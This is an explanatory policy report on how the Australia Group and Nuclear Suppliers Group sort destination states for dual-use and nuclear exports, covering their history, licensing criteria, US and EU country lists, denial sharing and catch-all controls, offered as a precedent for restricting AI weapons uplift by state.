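# Destination-based export controls of the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent for AI

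## What are the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are informal groups of governments that coordinate their controls on exports that could help another country build weapons of mass destruction. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear ones. Members agree on guidelines and on control lists, which are lists of items that need an export licence. Each government then writes those lists into its own law and decides for itself which sales to allow. Diplomats call this kind of arrangement an export control regime.

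Many entries on the lists are dual-use items, meaning equipment, materials, software and technology with both civilian and weapons uses, such as fermenters, corrosion-resistant pumps and common industrial chemicals. The lists contain no finished weapons. Officials usually can't tell from the item alone what it is for, so they also consider the buyer and the buyer's country. A control is destination-based if its strictness depends on the country of destination. Both groups have relied on some version of this kind of control since they began.

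That habit makes them a possible precedent for AI. A model that can coach a user through a difficult synthesis poses much the same problem as a fermenter, because both can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons laboratory. Weapons uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to make a weapon that comes from using an AI model. A developer could refuse such help to everybody. A developer or a government could also adopt a state-selective restriction, which denies weapons uplift, or the model that could give it, to some states and not to others. What do forty to fifty years of sorting states for nuclear and chemical trade suggest would follow from such a restriction? The suppliers have barely begun to address AI. The chair's statement from the Australia Group's June plenary in Paris records only that participants discussed AI and noted benefits as well as risks (Australia Group, 2026).

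### India's test and the nuclear group

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The device drew on Canadian and American technology (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). Canada had supplied the research reactor without safeguards, partly because the deal was made before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

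The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its parties from selling nuclear material or specially designed nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under a Swiss professor named Claude Zangger, to agree on what the clause covered. But India had stayed out of the treaty, and so had France, a major exporter that would not accept rules tied to it. In July 1974 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and his planning staff came up with the idea of a separate meeting of suppliers. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union, so the group included both sides of the Cold War from the start.

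The seven governments began meeting in London in 1975. They agreed fairly quickly on a trigger list of specifically nuclear items, whose export triggers a demand for safeguards in the recipient state. By the time the IAEA published their guidelines in 1978, fifteen governments had signed up. They could not agree on whether a buyer had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection (full-scope safeguards) or only those that used the imported goods. France refused the wider condition. Stewart argues that the suppliers then chose to stop meeting altogether, when they could have carried on with other business, and that this did harm. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but with no forum in which to raise the issue, it needed several years to arrange ad hoc controls with other suppliers.

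The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet again until 1991, when it reconvened mainly because Iraq's secret nuclear programme had been discovered. In 1992 its members finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply and adopted a second set of guidelines for dual-use items. The group is about fifty years old but has worked regularly for only about thirty-five years, so its record as a precedent is probably best counted from 1991.

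### Iraq's chemical weapons and the Australia Group

In March 1984, four specialists appointed by the UN Secretary-General spent six days in Iran, which was then at war with Iraq. They took liquid from an unexploded bomb, accepted a second sample from a later attack, and sent both to laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland. The laboratories identified mustard gas in one and the nerve agent tabun in the other.

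The UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) doesn't support the usual account of the Australia Group's origin, in which the UN team also discovered where Iraq had bought its chemicals. The Australia Group's *History* gives this account too. The specialists were asked to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons and, if so, which kind and how widely. They named no supplier of chemicals. The closest they came to the question of supply was to copy down some Spanish lettering on the bomb fuses.

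A fair amount of evidence about Western firms came from elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra* described a West German government investigation into two companies that had sold Iraq equipment for its chemical complex at Samarra. The Independent's *Why Britain backed down on banning Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons* reported, from a declassified Foreign Office file, that American intelligence suggested a pesticide plant north of Baghdad was making mustard gas with British equipment. Diplomats worried that the Indian contractor who built the factory had bought pumps from the British manufacturer Weir Pumps without disclosing what they were for.

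Governments reacted one at a time. Britain moved on 12 April 1984, seventeen days after the UN published its report. The minister, Paul Channon, told Parliament that eight chemicals, listed in Hansard (1984), would now need a licence for export to Iran or Iraq, and that the government would grant one only for genuine industrial use. He conceded that the chemicals had many normal uses and that several other countries sold them freely. The control was purely destination-based, since the order put no condition on exports of the same chemicals to other countries. It applied equally to Iraq and to Iran, the country under chemical attack. Five years later Britain extended the control on at least three of the chemicals to Libya and Syria, as Hansard (1989) records.

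Other countries wrote different export control lists, and buyers looked for gaps between them. Australia therefore proposed that the countries with controls meet to make them match. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. They dealt only with chemical weapons at first, and added biological weapons in the early 1990s after evidence emerged that weapons programmes were diverting dual-use biological materials.

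### Who belongs, and how the groups run

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments. Its own account, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), lists Russia among the original participants and gives 2004 as the year China joined. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, remain outside the group, although all three have declared that they will follow its guidelines.

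The Australia Group has 42 member states plus the European Union. India, the newest member, joined in 2018. Russia and China have never joined. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, points out that this is the only one of the four main export control regimes without Russia, and that the others have made little progress since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Like-minded members seem to find it easier to agree on changes to the lists, but Brockmann finds no major reform of the group in the past ten years.

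A state can adhere to either group without joining by unilaterally declaring that it will apply the group's guidelines. Nobody has to accept the declaration, nobody checks it, and the adherent gets no vote. Kazakhstan adhered to the Australia Group in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025.

Both groups decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new member or a new list entry. Each holds an annual plenary, supported by expert meetings on the lists, enforcement and what suspect buyers have been trying to obtain. The discussions are confidential, but the guidelines and lists are public. Much of the work concerns small technical details. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) briefed diplomats in New York in May, its example of a recent change was an amendment to the entry for turboexpanders that adjusted an outlet temperature range and added helium.

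Both groups have little central administration. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and houses its small secretariat in the Australian foreign ministry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a rotating chair and no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its documents, the United States runs its information-sharing system and Germany hosts its website. Neither group issues licences or votes on them. The guidelines are not legally binding and have force only through national law, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence answers to its own government's customs officers and prosecutors.

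### The treaties underneath

Three treaties are the legal basis for the controls. Each imposes a duty not to help with weapons and includes a "peaceful-uses clause" that protects peaceful trade and cooperation.

- **Nuclear.** Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III.2 sets the safeguards condition on exports. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, trace how suppliers and developing states read that article differently.
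- **Biological.** Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids transfers that would help anyone make biological weapons. Under Article X, parties must carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.
- **Chemical.** Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention prohibits. Article XI protects trade and development in chemistry for peaceful purposes, and rules out trade restrictions among the parties that are incompatible with the convention.

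The Australia Group was already eight years old when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. Its members had built a control system before any treaty banned making or selling chemical weapons (the Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt with use). None of the three treaties sets out how a supplier should tell a weapons programme's order from a fertiliser plant's, or who should decide. The suppliers settled both questions themselves, which is a large part of what the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, objects to.

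Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states, including those outside the groups and treaties, to maintain effective national controls over exports and trans-shipments that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It was aimed mainly at terrorists and other non-state buyers. The resolution does not require states to adopt the groups' lists, but many governments did because the lists were free and ready to use. Brockmann reports that most of the states that have since set up control systems use some variation of the Australia Group's lists, often by copying the European Union's list, which merges the lists of all the regimes.

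### One licence, from order to decision

Suppose a chemical company in an Australia Group country gets an order for ten tonnes of thiodiglycol from a textile firm abroad. Thiodiglycol is useful in dyeing cloth, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step, and it was among the eight chemicals covered by Britain's 1984 export control order.

The company looks it up on the national control list and finds it there. In 1984 the next question would have been whether the buyer was in Iran or Iraq. Under the group's present approach a listed chemical is subject to control wherever it is going, and the destination affects how hard officials look. (Had the chemical been on no list, the sale would normally have needed no licence, unless somebody knew or suspected a weapons use. Catch-all controls exist for that case.)

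The company applies to its national licensing authority, giving the buyer, the quantity, the stated use and any assurances the buyer has provided. Officials then consider the factors listed in the group's guidelines, which Romania's National Agency for Export Controls' *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005) reprints. They ask whether ten tonnes makes sense for a dye works of that size, whether anyone in the deal has previously been involved in illegal procurement or diverted a shipment, and whether the buyer can store the chemical safely. They also consider the recipient state's chemical activities and aims, its export controls, and the treaties that apply. And they want to be satisfied that the goods will not be sent on to a third country.

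Next they check whether another member has already refused this buyer. A government that refuses an export sends the other members a confidential denial notification. Under the no-undercut rule, a member that receives essentially the same application must consult the government that refused before approving the sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar rule for dual-use items. The duty is only to consult, so the second government may still approve the sale. Even so, one refusal can make it harder for a buyer to buy from forty-odd countries without any collective decision by them.

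The exporting government must refuse if it judges that the buyer intends the chemical for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Otherwise it may approve the export, with or without extra conditions. The guidelines leave this decision to the government's "sole and sovereign judgment". For an item on the nuclear trigger list, the buyer's government, as well as the buyer, must give formal assurances about peaceful use, safeguards and resale.

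The Australia Group's guidelines allow faster licensing for exports to destinations with "consistently excellent non proliferation credentials", and each government decides for itself which countries qualify.

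## How do the groups decide which states may receive what?

Neither group publishes a list of forbidden countries, and Iran and North Korea appear in neither set of guidelines. Members agree on what a supplier should establish about the buyer and the buyer's state before approving a sale, and each government writes its own rules for named destinations. Most of the distinctions between countries that exporters encounter come from these national rules, which follow the agreed criteria only loosely.

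Some criteria concern a state's legal position, such as the treaties it has joined and the inspections it accepts. Others concern what the state or the buyer has done. The rest require a political judgement about what a government intends. A government can choose to join a treaty and can improve its record over time, but it has little control over a supplier's opinion of it.

### Safeguards come first for nuclear items

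The trigger list covers reactors, nuclear fuel, enrichment plants and other items made specially for nuclear use, and here the main test is legal. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should export these items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has full-scope safeguards in force. The term "non-nuclear-weapon state" comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and takes in every country except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Pakistan and Israel all have nuclear weapons, but for this purpose they count as non-nuclear-weapon states and fail the test. (The members made an exception for India in 2008.)

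The Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliges its non-nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards, so most of them meet the main requirement. In the formal assurances, their governments promise that the goods won't go into any nuclear explosive, that they will accept safeguards on the supplied items if the wider agreement ever ends, and that anyone they pass the items on to will make the same promises. A supplier may help a state without full-scope safeguards if an existing facility can't run safely otherwise. Contracts from before 3 April 1992 are also exempt, and if a supplier's government accepted the guidelines later, the exemption runs until the day it accepted them.

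A supplier can refuse a state that meets every legal condition. In 1994 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added the Non-Proliferation Principle, under which a supplier should approve a transfer only when it is satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. This principle overrides the other provisions. According to the group's own account, which the IAEA circulated, it is for rare cases in which membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't guarantee good faith. Iraq, for example, belonged to the treaty and had accepted safeguards throughout its secret weapons programme.

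On paper, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has set responses to misconduct. If the IAEA reports that a state is in serious breach of its safeguards agreement, suppliers should consider suspending trigger-list exports while the agency investigates. If the IAEA's Board of Governors then finds non-compliance, or decides that inspectors can't rule out diversion, the group's members hold a special plenary within a month. There they compare national policies and look for a suitable response, but each government still decides on its own exports.

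### The 2011 conditions for enrichment and reprocessing

Enrichment plants raise the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent fuel. Either can produce material for a bomb. For decades suppliers had agreed only to show restraint in selling them. In July 2011 the group's Dutch chair, Piet de Klerk, sent the IAEA a stricter text on behalf of 46 governments, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). Suppliers should now refuse enrichment and reprocessing facilities, equipment and technology to any state that fails one of these conditions:

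1. It is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies fully with it.
2. The IAEA has no open report of a serious safeguards breach against it, and the Board is not demanding further steps from it.
3. It adheres to the group's guidelines and has told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
4. It has an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, keeps safeguards in place permanently and covers resale.
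5. It has promised the supplier to guard the plant to an agreed standard.
6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and accepts the international safety conventions.

The recipient also needs an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. Until it has one, it can rely on a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board, an option that suits Argentina and Brazil.

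Even a state that passes faces restrictions on what it receives. For enrichment methods already proven at scale by the end of 2008, the buyer may own a working plant, but suppliers should avoid handing over the design and manufacturing know-how and should sell the plant on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. They should also seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

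Most of these conditions are matters of record, and a government knows how to meet them. The requirement to adhere to the group's guidelines is more awkward, because a state may have had no part in writing them. The conditions are a minimum, and each supplier may also weigh "any relevant factors" at its own discretion, so a state that meets every condition is eligible for the technology but not entitled to it. The current guidelines, from July 2023, keep the 2011 conditions almost word for word.

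### Dual-use items and the question of risk

Suppliers of machine tools, vacuum pumps and industrial chemicals can't rely on safeguards in the same way, because no inspector monitors how a car factory uses its lathe. Both groups therefore consider how likely the goods are to end up in a weapons programme. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a supplier should refuse a transfer where there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. The equivalent phrase in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) is "a significant risk of diversion". Neither group has defined how much risk is unacceptable or significant, but each gives its members an open-ended list of factors to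 consider.

The table sorts the main criteria for recipient states and buyers by what they depend on.

| | Nuclear trigger list | Nuclear dual-use items | Australia Group items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty status | Full-scope safeguards in force | Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a regional equivalent, with full-scope safeguards | Whether the chemical and biological weapons conventions apply |
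| Conduct | IAEA findings of a safeguards breach; weak controls on re-export | Illegal procurement, earlier diversion or refusal; compliance with non-proliferation obligations; weak controls on re-export | Illegal procurement, earlier diversion or refusal; quality of the state's export controls |
| Political judgement | Whether the supplier is "satisfied" that the export won't aid proliferation | Whether the government's actions, statements and policies support non-proliferation | The "capabilities and objectives" of the state's chemical and biological activities |

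For nuclear dual-use items, treaty status is one factor among several, whereas for the trigger list it is decisive. A supplier may sell a listed machine tool to a company in a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it is confident about how the tool will be used. Neither group assigns weights to its factors, so two governments could apply the same factors to the same order in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

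The Australia Group's factors do not include membership of the group. Members give one another better treatment through each government's discretion to speed up licences for countries with "consistently excellent" credentials. The members have published no common list of such countries, and their choices differ.

### How American law turns criteria into columns

*Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that three US agencies share control of nuclear exports. The commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Energy Department handles nuclear technology and assistance, and the Commerce Department covers dual-use items. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also licenses dual-use chemical and biological items. Its rules are a useful example of how a government sorts states, because BIS publishes the result as a chart.

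An exporter first finds the item's entry on the control list, which gives a reason for control, such as chemical and biological weapons, and a column number. The exporter then finds the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, which is part of BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. A cross where the country's row meets the column means that the sale needs a licence, unless one of several standing exceptions applies. In the March 2026 version, Australia has a cross in one of the sixteen columns, Germany in four, Kenya in ten and Pakistan in twelve.

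Behind the chart are the country groups, the lists that place states together for licensing. The August 2026 copy of BIS's *Country Groups* has these among others:

- **A:3** contains the members of the Australia Group, and **A:4** most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.
- **A:5** and **A:6** bear no regime's name. BIS uses them to give wider exceptions to countries that the United States trusts.
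- **D:2** contains states of nuclear concern, and **D:3** states of chemical and biological concern.
- **E** contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, because of American terrorism designations or embargoes.

A state can be in more than one of these groups. Israel and Taiwan, for instance, have places in both A and D.

BIS's *Control Policy* contains the rules that use these country groups. For most chemical and biological items, the licence requirement covers every destination outside A:3. For nuclear dual-use items on the suppliers' common list, it covers every destination outside A:4. The United States also controls some nuclear-related items of its own, but only for export to D:2 states, China and Macau. Whether a destination needs a licence therefore depends mostly on whether it belongs to the relevant group, although the groups' own criteria for judging recipients hardly mention membership.

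Until April 2005, American exporters of chemical-plant equipment needed a licence on chemical and biological grounds only for certain countries of concern, so a buyer in Kenya or Peru could order a listed reactor vessel without one. BIS then extended the requirement to every country outside the Australia Group. *Expansion of the Country Scope of the License Requirements* (2005) explains that BIS wanted to match the group's guidelines and expected more licence applications as a result. The United States thus replaced a list of states it distrusted with a list of states it trusted, and exports to dozens of countries that nobody had accused of anything began to require a licence. The D:3 list still matters for the standing exceptions, but only one licence requirement for chemical and biological reasons now depends on it, and that requirement concerns certain medical products.

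There is a case for replacing a list of suspect states with a worldwide requirement. A list insults the states on it, misses programmes that nobody has found yet, and encourages buyers to order through an unlisted neighbour. A worldwide requirement lets officials see the order before the pump is shipped. The drawback is that ordinary buyers in non-member states have to wait for permission that their competitors in member states don't need.

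### Where politics enters

China, Russia and Belarus belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but BIS excludes all three from A:4. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, BIS also adopted a policy of denial for applications to export nuclear and chemical items to Russia or Belarus, though it can make exceptions for cases such as civil space cooperation and Russian-built nuclear power stations. The policy has little to do with whether a Russian factory would divert a particular valve to a bomb, since Russia has had nuclear weapons since 1949.

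The recipient's politics also affect ordinary applications. When American officials assess a country's nuclear credentials, they consider its treaties and safeguards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group recommends. They also consider whether it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and how willing it is to consult on non-proliferation generally, neither of which is on the group's list of factors.

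Some regime members receive more favourable treatment than others. In 2024 the United States removed further licence requirements for Australia and Britain as part of AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership. BIS's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States* (2024) justifies the change on the grounds that both countries belong to all four export control regimes, are among America's closest allies and have long-standing defence arrangements with it. Germany and Japan also belong to all four regimes but did not get the same relief.

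The clearest recent case is the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to neither group. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the country out of D:3 and its missile equivalent, D:4, and into A:5. The same rule gave approved Emirati buyers licence-free access to advanced AI chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, cites the country's help against Iran, its defence partnership with Washington, more than a trillion dollars of Emirati investment in the United States, and the country's export controls and cooperation in stopping diversion. Only the controls and that cooperation correspond to a criterion in either group's guidelines. They probably did matter to the decision, since the Emirates have long been a trans-shipment hub and better enforcement there has real value. But a country with equally good controls and no military ties to Washington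 would struggle to make the same case.

### The European Union's short list

By contrast, the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation starts by requiring an authorisation to send any listed item out of the Union. It then gives standing permission, called EU001, for most listed items going to nine destinations: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, Britain and the United States. A company using EU001 notifies its national authority and keeps records, but doesn't have to apply for each sale. It can't use the permission if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the goods may go to a weapons programme.

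Six Australia Group members are neither in the EU nor on its EU001 list: Argentina, India, Mexico, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. All six are in the US Country Group A:3. An American company can therefore ship a listed chemical pump to a buyer in South Korea without a licence, but a French company selling the same pump to that buyer can't rely on EU001. The US and the EU follow the same guidelines and use the same list of items, but disagree about whether South Korea has earned an exemption. This may not matter much to a purchaser in a country with many suppliers, but it makes it hard for an outsider to work out what a state must do to count as trustworthy, because there isn't one answer.

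### How one refusal travels

Governments tell one another which exports they have refused, though they share fewer opinions about states than one might expect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group set up its system of denial notifications for dual-use items in 1992. Under the no-undercut rule, a government must consult the one that issued a denial before approving essentially the same sale. For chemicals and biological agents, the Australia Group counts a sale as essentially the same if it involves the same substance and the same consignee. For equipment, similar specifications are enough. The duty to consult lapses if the first government withdraws its denial or lets it expire, and it doesn't cover refusals of unlisted goods.

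Suppose Dutch officials refuse to let a trading company buy a flow-forming machine, which can shape the thin cylinders used in centrifuges. If the company tries a German manufacturer, German officials have to consult the Dutch. If it orders something different from Italy, the no-undercut rule doesn't apply, but Italian officials will still count the earlier refusal against it, because previous denials are among the factors that members consider. If a second member also refuses another company in the same country, and both denials are still active, the Nuclear Suppliers Group calls on its members to be especially restrained in selling sensitive nuclear technology to that state, even though its government may have no connection with either company.

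This is sensible if the first refusal was right. A government that has intelligence on a front company can warn the others without proving anything in public. It is less sensible if the refusal was a mistake or served a commercial or political purpose. Neither group's guidelines give the buyer a way to see the notification or contest it. An official in the second country who approves the sale after consulting takes the blame if it goes wrong, but would face little blame for refusing.

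In the account circulated by the IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group says that its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. This is plausible given how the criteria work, but nobody outside the group can check it because notifications of refusals are confidential. A count of refusals also leaves out orders that a buyer gave up on or a supplier never took.

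### What a state gains by joining or adhering

A state that joins takes part in the exchange of export denials and intelligence, and gets a vote and therefore a veto. Membership can also make buying easier. After the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted Brazil, Latvia and Ukraine, the United States added all three to its Country Group A:4 in April 2001, which reduced their licensing requirements for nuclear dual-use goods. But this benefit depends on the supplier, and membership has not guaranteed it for China or Russia. It also doesn't extend to the trigger list, where members that import nuclear items give the same assurances as non-members.

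A candidate for membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group should be able to supply listed items, or at least have them pass through its territory. It should also have working export controls and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent. The Australia Group requires a candidate to be a manufacturer, exporter or trans-shipper of listed items, and to be a party in good standing to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. Brockmann reads this as a way to keep out states that only receive such goods. A poor country that buys fermenters and makes none is therefore subject to the rules but can't qualify to help write them.

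The Australia Group deliberately admits new members slowly. A government first sends an expression of interest, and the members open proceedings unless one of them objects. The government then submits a formal application describing its laws, and the members examine it, ask questions and decide by consensus. Only Mexico, in 2013, and India have joined since 2007. Brockmann thinks that Singapore and the Philippines, which have advanced controls based on the group's lists, would be well placed to apply or to adhere.

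Any state can adhere, but most seem to gain little from it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that a declaration of adherence gives a state "no rights or privileges", which slightly understates the benefits. Adherence is one of the 2011 conditions for receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under the dual-use guidelines, a supplier should also obtain a veto over resale when it exports to a country that doesn't adhere, but need not do so for one that does. Neither advantage matters much to a country that only wants a few machine tools for its own use.

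The Australia Group offers its adherents still less. Brockmann found that it vaguely promises them broader information and in practice provides invitations to meetings, help with implementation and briefings on changes to the lists. Adhering doesn't change American licence requirements, because the exemption for chemical and biological items covers only members. Kazakhstan is still in D:3 more than ten years after adhering. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not sent the formal notification by mid-2025. Adherence can look like second-class membership, and in Brockmann's interviews and conversations with officials, some states also saw little benefit beyond what their treaty obligations already required.

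A government that wants easier access to these goods probably does better to pass and enforce a good export control law, whether or not it makes a declaration. Suppliers in both groups consider the recipient's controls when they assess the risk of diversion. Brockmann also points to a growing body of research suggesting that states with comprehensive controls have become more trusted partners in high-technology trade, which would be a modest benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's vote.

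### One pump, four destinations

An American company makes a corrosion-resistant pump for chemical plants. Pumps of this type are on the Australia Group's equipment list and fall under entry 2B350 of the US control list. The pump can move acids in a fertiliser works or the ingredients of a nerve agent. Four customers order one each.

The first is in Germany, which belongs to the Australia Group and is in A:3, so the company needs no licence on chemical-weapons grounds. It can ship the pump as long as it has no reason to think the customer is making weapons.

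The next order comes from a copper refinery in Chile. Chile is a party to both weapons conventions and is in none of the D groups, but it is outside the Australia Group, so the company must apply for a licence. BIS officials consider whether the pump would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. They look at the refinery, the stated use, any middlemen, and Chile's credentials and export controls. None of these factors counts against an honest refinery, so approval is likely. BIS estimates that the application takes about half an hour to complete, not counting the time spent collecting documents and waiting. Before April 2005 the order would not have needed this licence. It would still need one today if Chile formally adhered to the Australia Group.

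Until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in D:3. The basic licence requirement for a customer there was the same as for Chile, but D:3 countries were excluded from some of the exceptions. The company could not, for example, have used the usual exception for temporary exports to show the pump at a trade fair in Dubai. Since 10 July, if the company meets the conditions of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, it has been able to send the pump without a licence to an Emirati ministry or to a business that BIS has approved by name. A state-owned desalination company doesn't qualify merely because the government owns it. According to the Federal Register notice, exports to an Emirati firm without approval still need a licence.

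The last customer is in Cuba, for which the Country Chart has no crosses. The exporter must instead follow separate embargo rules, which cover far more than the control list, and American officials refuse most applications under them. Cuba is a party to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, and the embargo long predates the Australia Group. A Spanish manufacturer of the same pump would apply for an ordinary export licence, and officials in Madrid would judge the order under the group's guidelines.

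## How do catch-all controls reach goods that are on no list?

The pump in those four orders was easy to deal with because it was on the control list. List entries describe goods by measurable features such as materials and flow rates, so a similar pump in ordinary stainless steel would probably fall outside the entry. It would corrode sooner, but a weapons programme might accept that to avoid a licence application. Size limits leave a similar gap. Until June 2002, the Australia Group's list covered only fermenters of 100 litres or more, so a buyer could order several 90-litre ones instead. The Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002) records that the group then lowered the threshold to 20 litres.

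Lists also fall behind technology. Brockmann observes that governments hesitate to list an emerging technology while its technical characteristics are still changing, partly because they don't want to obstruct research or lose business. Many prefer to talk to the firms and laboratories involved and to rely on catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods when a weapons use is known or suspected. Even a garden hose can need a licence under such a control if the exporter knows it is going to a nerve-agent plant.

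### What the groups agreed

In June 2002 the Australia Group became the first export control regime to put a catch-all in its public guidelines. An exporter needs authorisation if its government informs it that unlisted items may be for use in connection with chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. The government can therefore require authorisation when weapons use is only a possibility, although the exporter does not have to report until it is aware of that purpose. In the 2002 text this clause applied only to members, but it is now in the main body of the guidelines, so non-members that adhere to them take it on too.

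Under the nuclear equivalent, paragraph 5 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, members should require authorisation for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. This is narrower than the rules for listed goods, which also cover nuclear fuel work outside safeguards. Read literally, the paragraph would cover an ordinary vacuum pump bound for an uninspected enrichment plant only if someone could connect the plant with a bomb, though an official who wanted to stop the sale could probably do so.

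Both groups encourage their members to tell one another about catch-all refusals. But the Australia Group's no-undercut rule doesn't cover these refusals, so a buyer who fails to get an unlisted pump in one country may still get one in another. The EU has closed part of this gap among its own members by having them examine one another's refusals for unlisted goods, as they already did for listed goods.

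### Informed, aware or suspicious

Governments have turned these short clauses into law in different ways. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) has three triggers in Article 4. The United States has separate rules for nuclear uses (section 744.2 of its export regulations) and for chemical and biological ones (section 744.4). The table compares them.

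| Trigger | EU, Article 4 | US nuclear rule, 744.2 | US chemical and biological rule, 744.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government informs the exporter | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter needs a licence |
| The exporter knows | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence | It needs a licence, except for 22 countries | It needs a licence for any country; a narrower clause on whole chemical plants exempts Australia Group members |
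| The exporter suspects | It needs a licence only if its own member state has adopted this trigger | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |

A French company that knows its goods are intended for a weapons use reports this and waits for officials to decide whether it needs a licence. An American company with the same knowledge already needs a licence, so it has to apply for one or drop the sale.

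American law lacks a suspicion trigger, but this matters less than it seems to because the law defines knowledge broadly. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability", which officials may infer from an exporter's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, so a sales manager can't avoid liability by taking care not to ask. The EU regulation doesn't define "aware", which leaves national authorities and courts more room to differ.

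### Friendly states and the nuclear catch-all

A catch-all control depends on what the goods are for, and in American nuclear law it also depends on where they are going. The knowledge trigger in *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), applies to every destination except those in a separate supplement. That supplement, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 744*, lists 22 countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Turkey and 17 in western and northern Europe. BIS last amended it in 2001. It omits South Korea, Poland and Switzerland, although all three belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

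The exemption has practical effects because the American rule goes further than paragraph 5 and covers work on enrichment and reprocessing even under safeguards. Brazil and the Netherlands both enrich uranium under IAEA inspection. Under this rule, an American company needs a licence to knowingly sell an ordinary, unlisted pump to the Brazilian plant, but not to the Dutch one. The exemption also covers nuclear explosive work, so the rule doesn't require a licence for a part that the exporter knows is for a British or French warhead (though other rules may). BIS could still impose a requirement by notice, since the clause on notices exempts no countries.

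The chemical and biological rule used to work similarly. Until 30 March 2005, its knowledge trigger covered only the countries of concern in Country Group D:3, so an exporter who knew of a chemical weapons programme in another country needed no licence under that trigger, although BIS could already require one for any destination by sending a notice. BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended the trigger to all countries, including Australia Group members, to match the group's guidelines. The current text, BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, still treats Australia Group countries differently in one respect. An exporter needs a licence to help build or run a whole plant for certain precursor chemicals, the ingredients of chemical weapons, unless the plant is in one of those countries.

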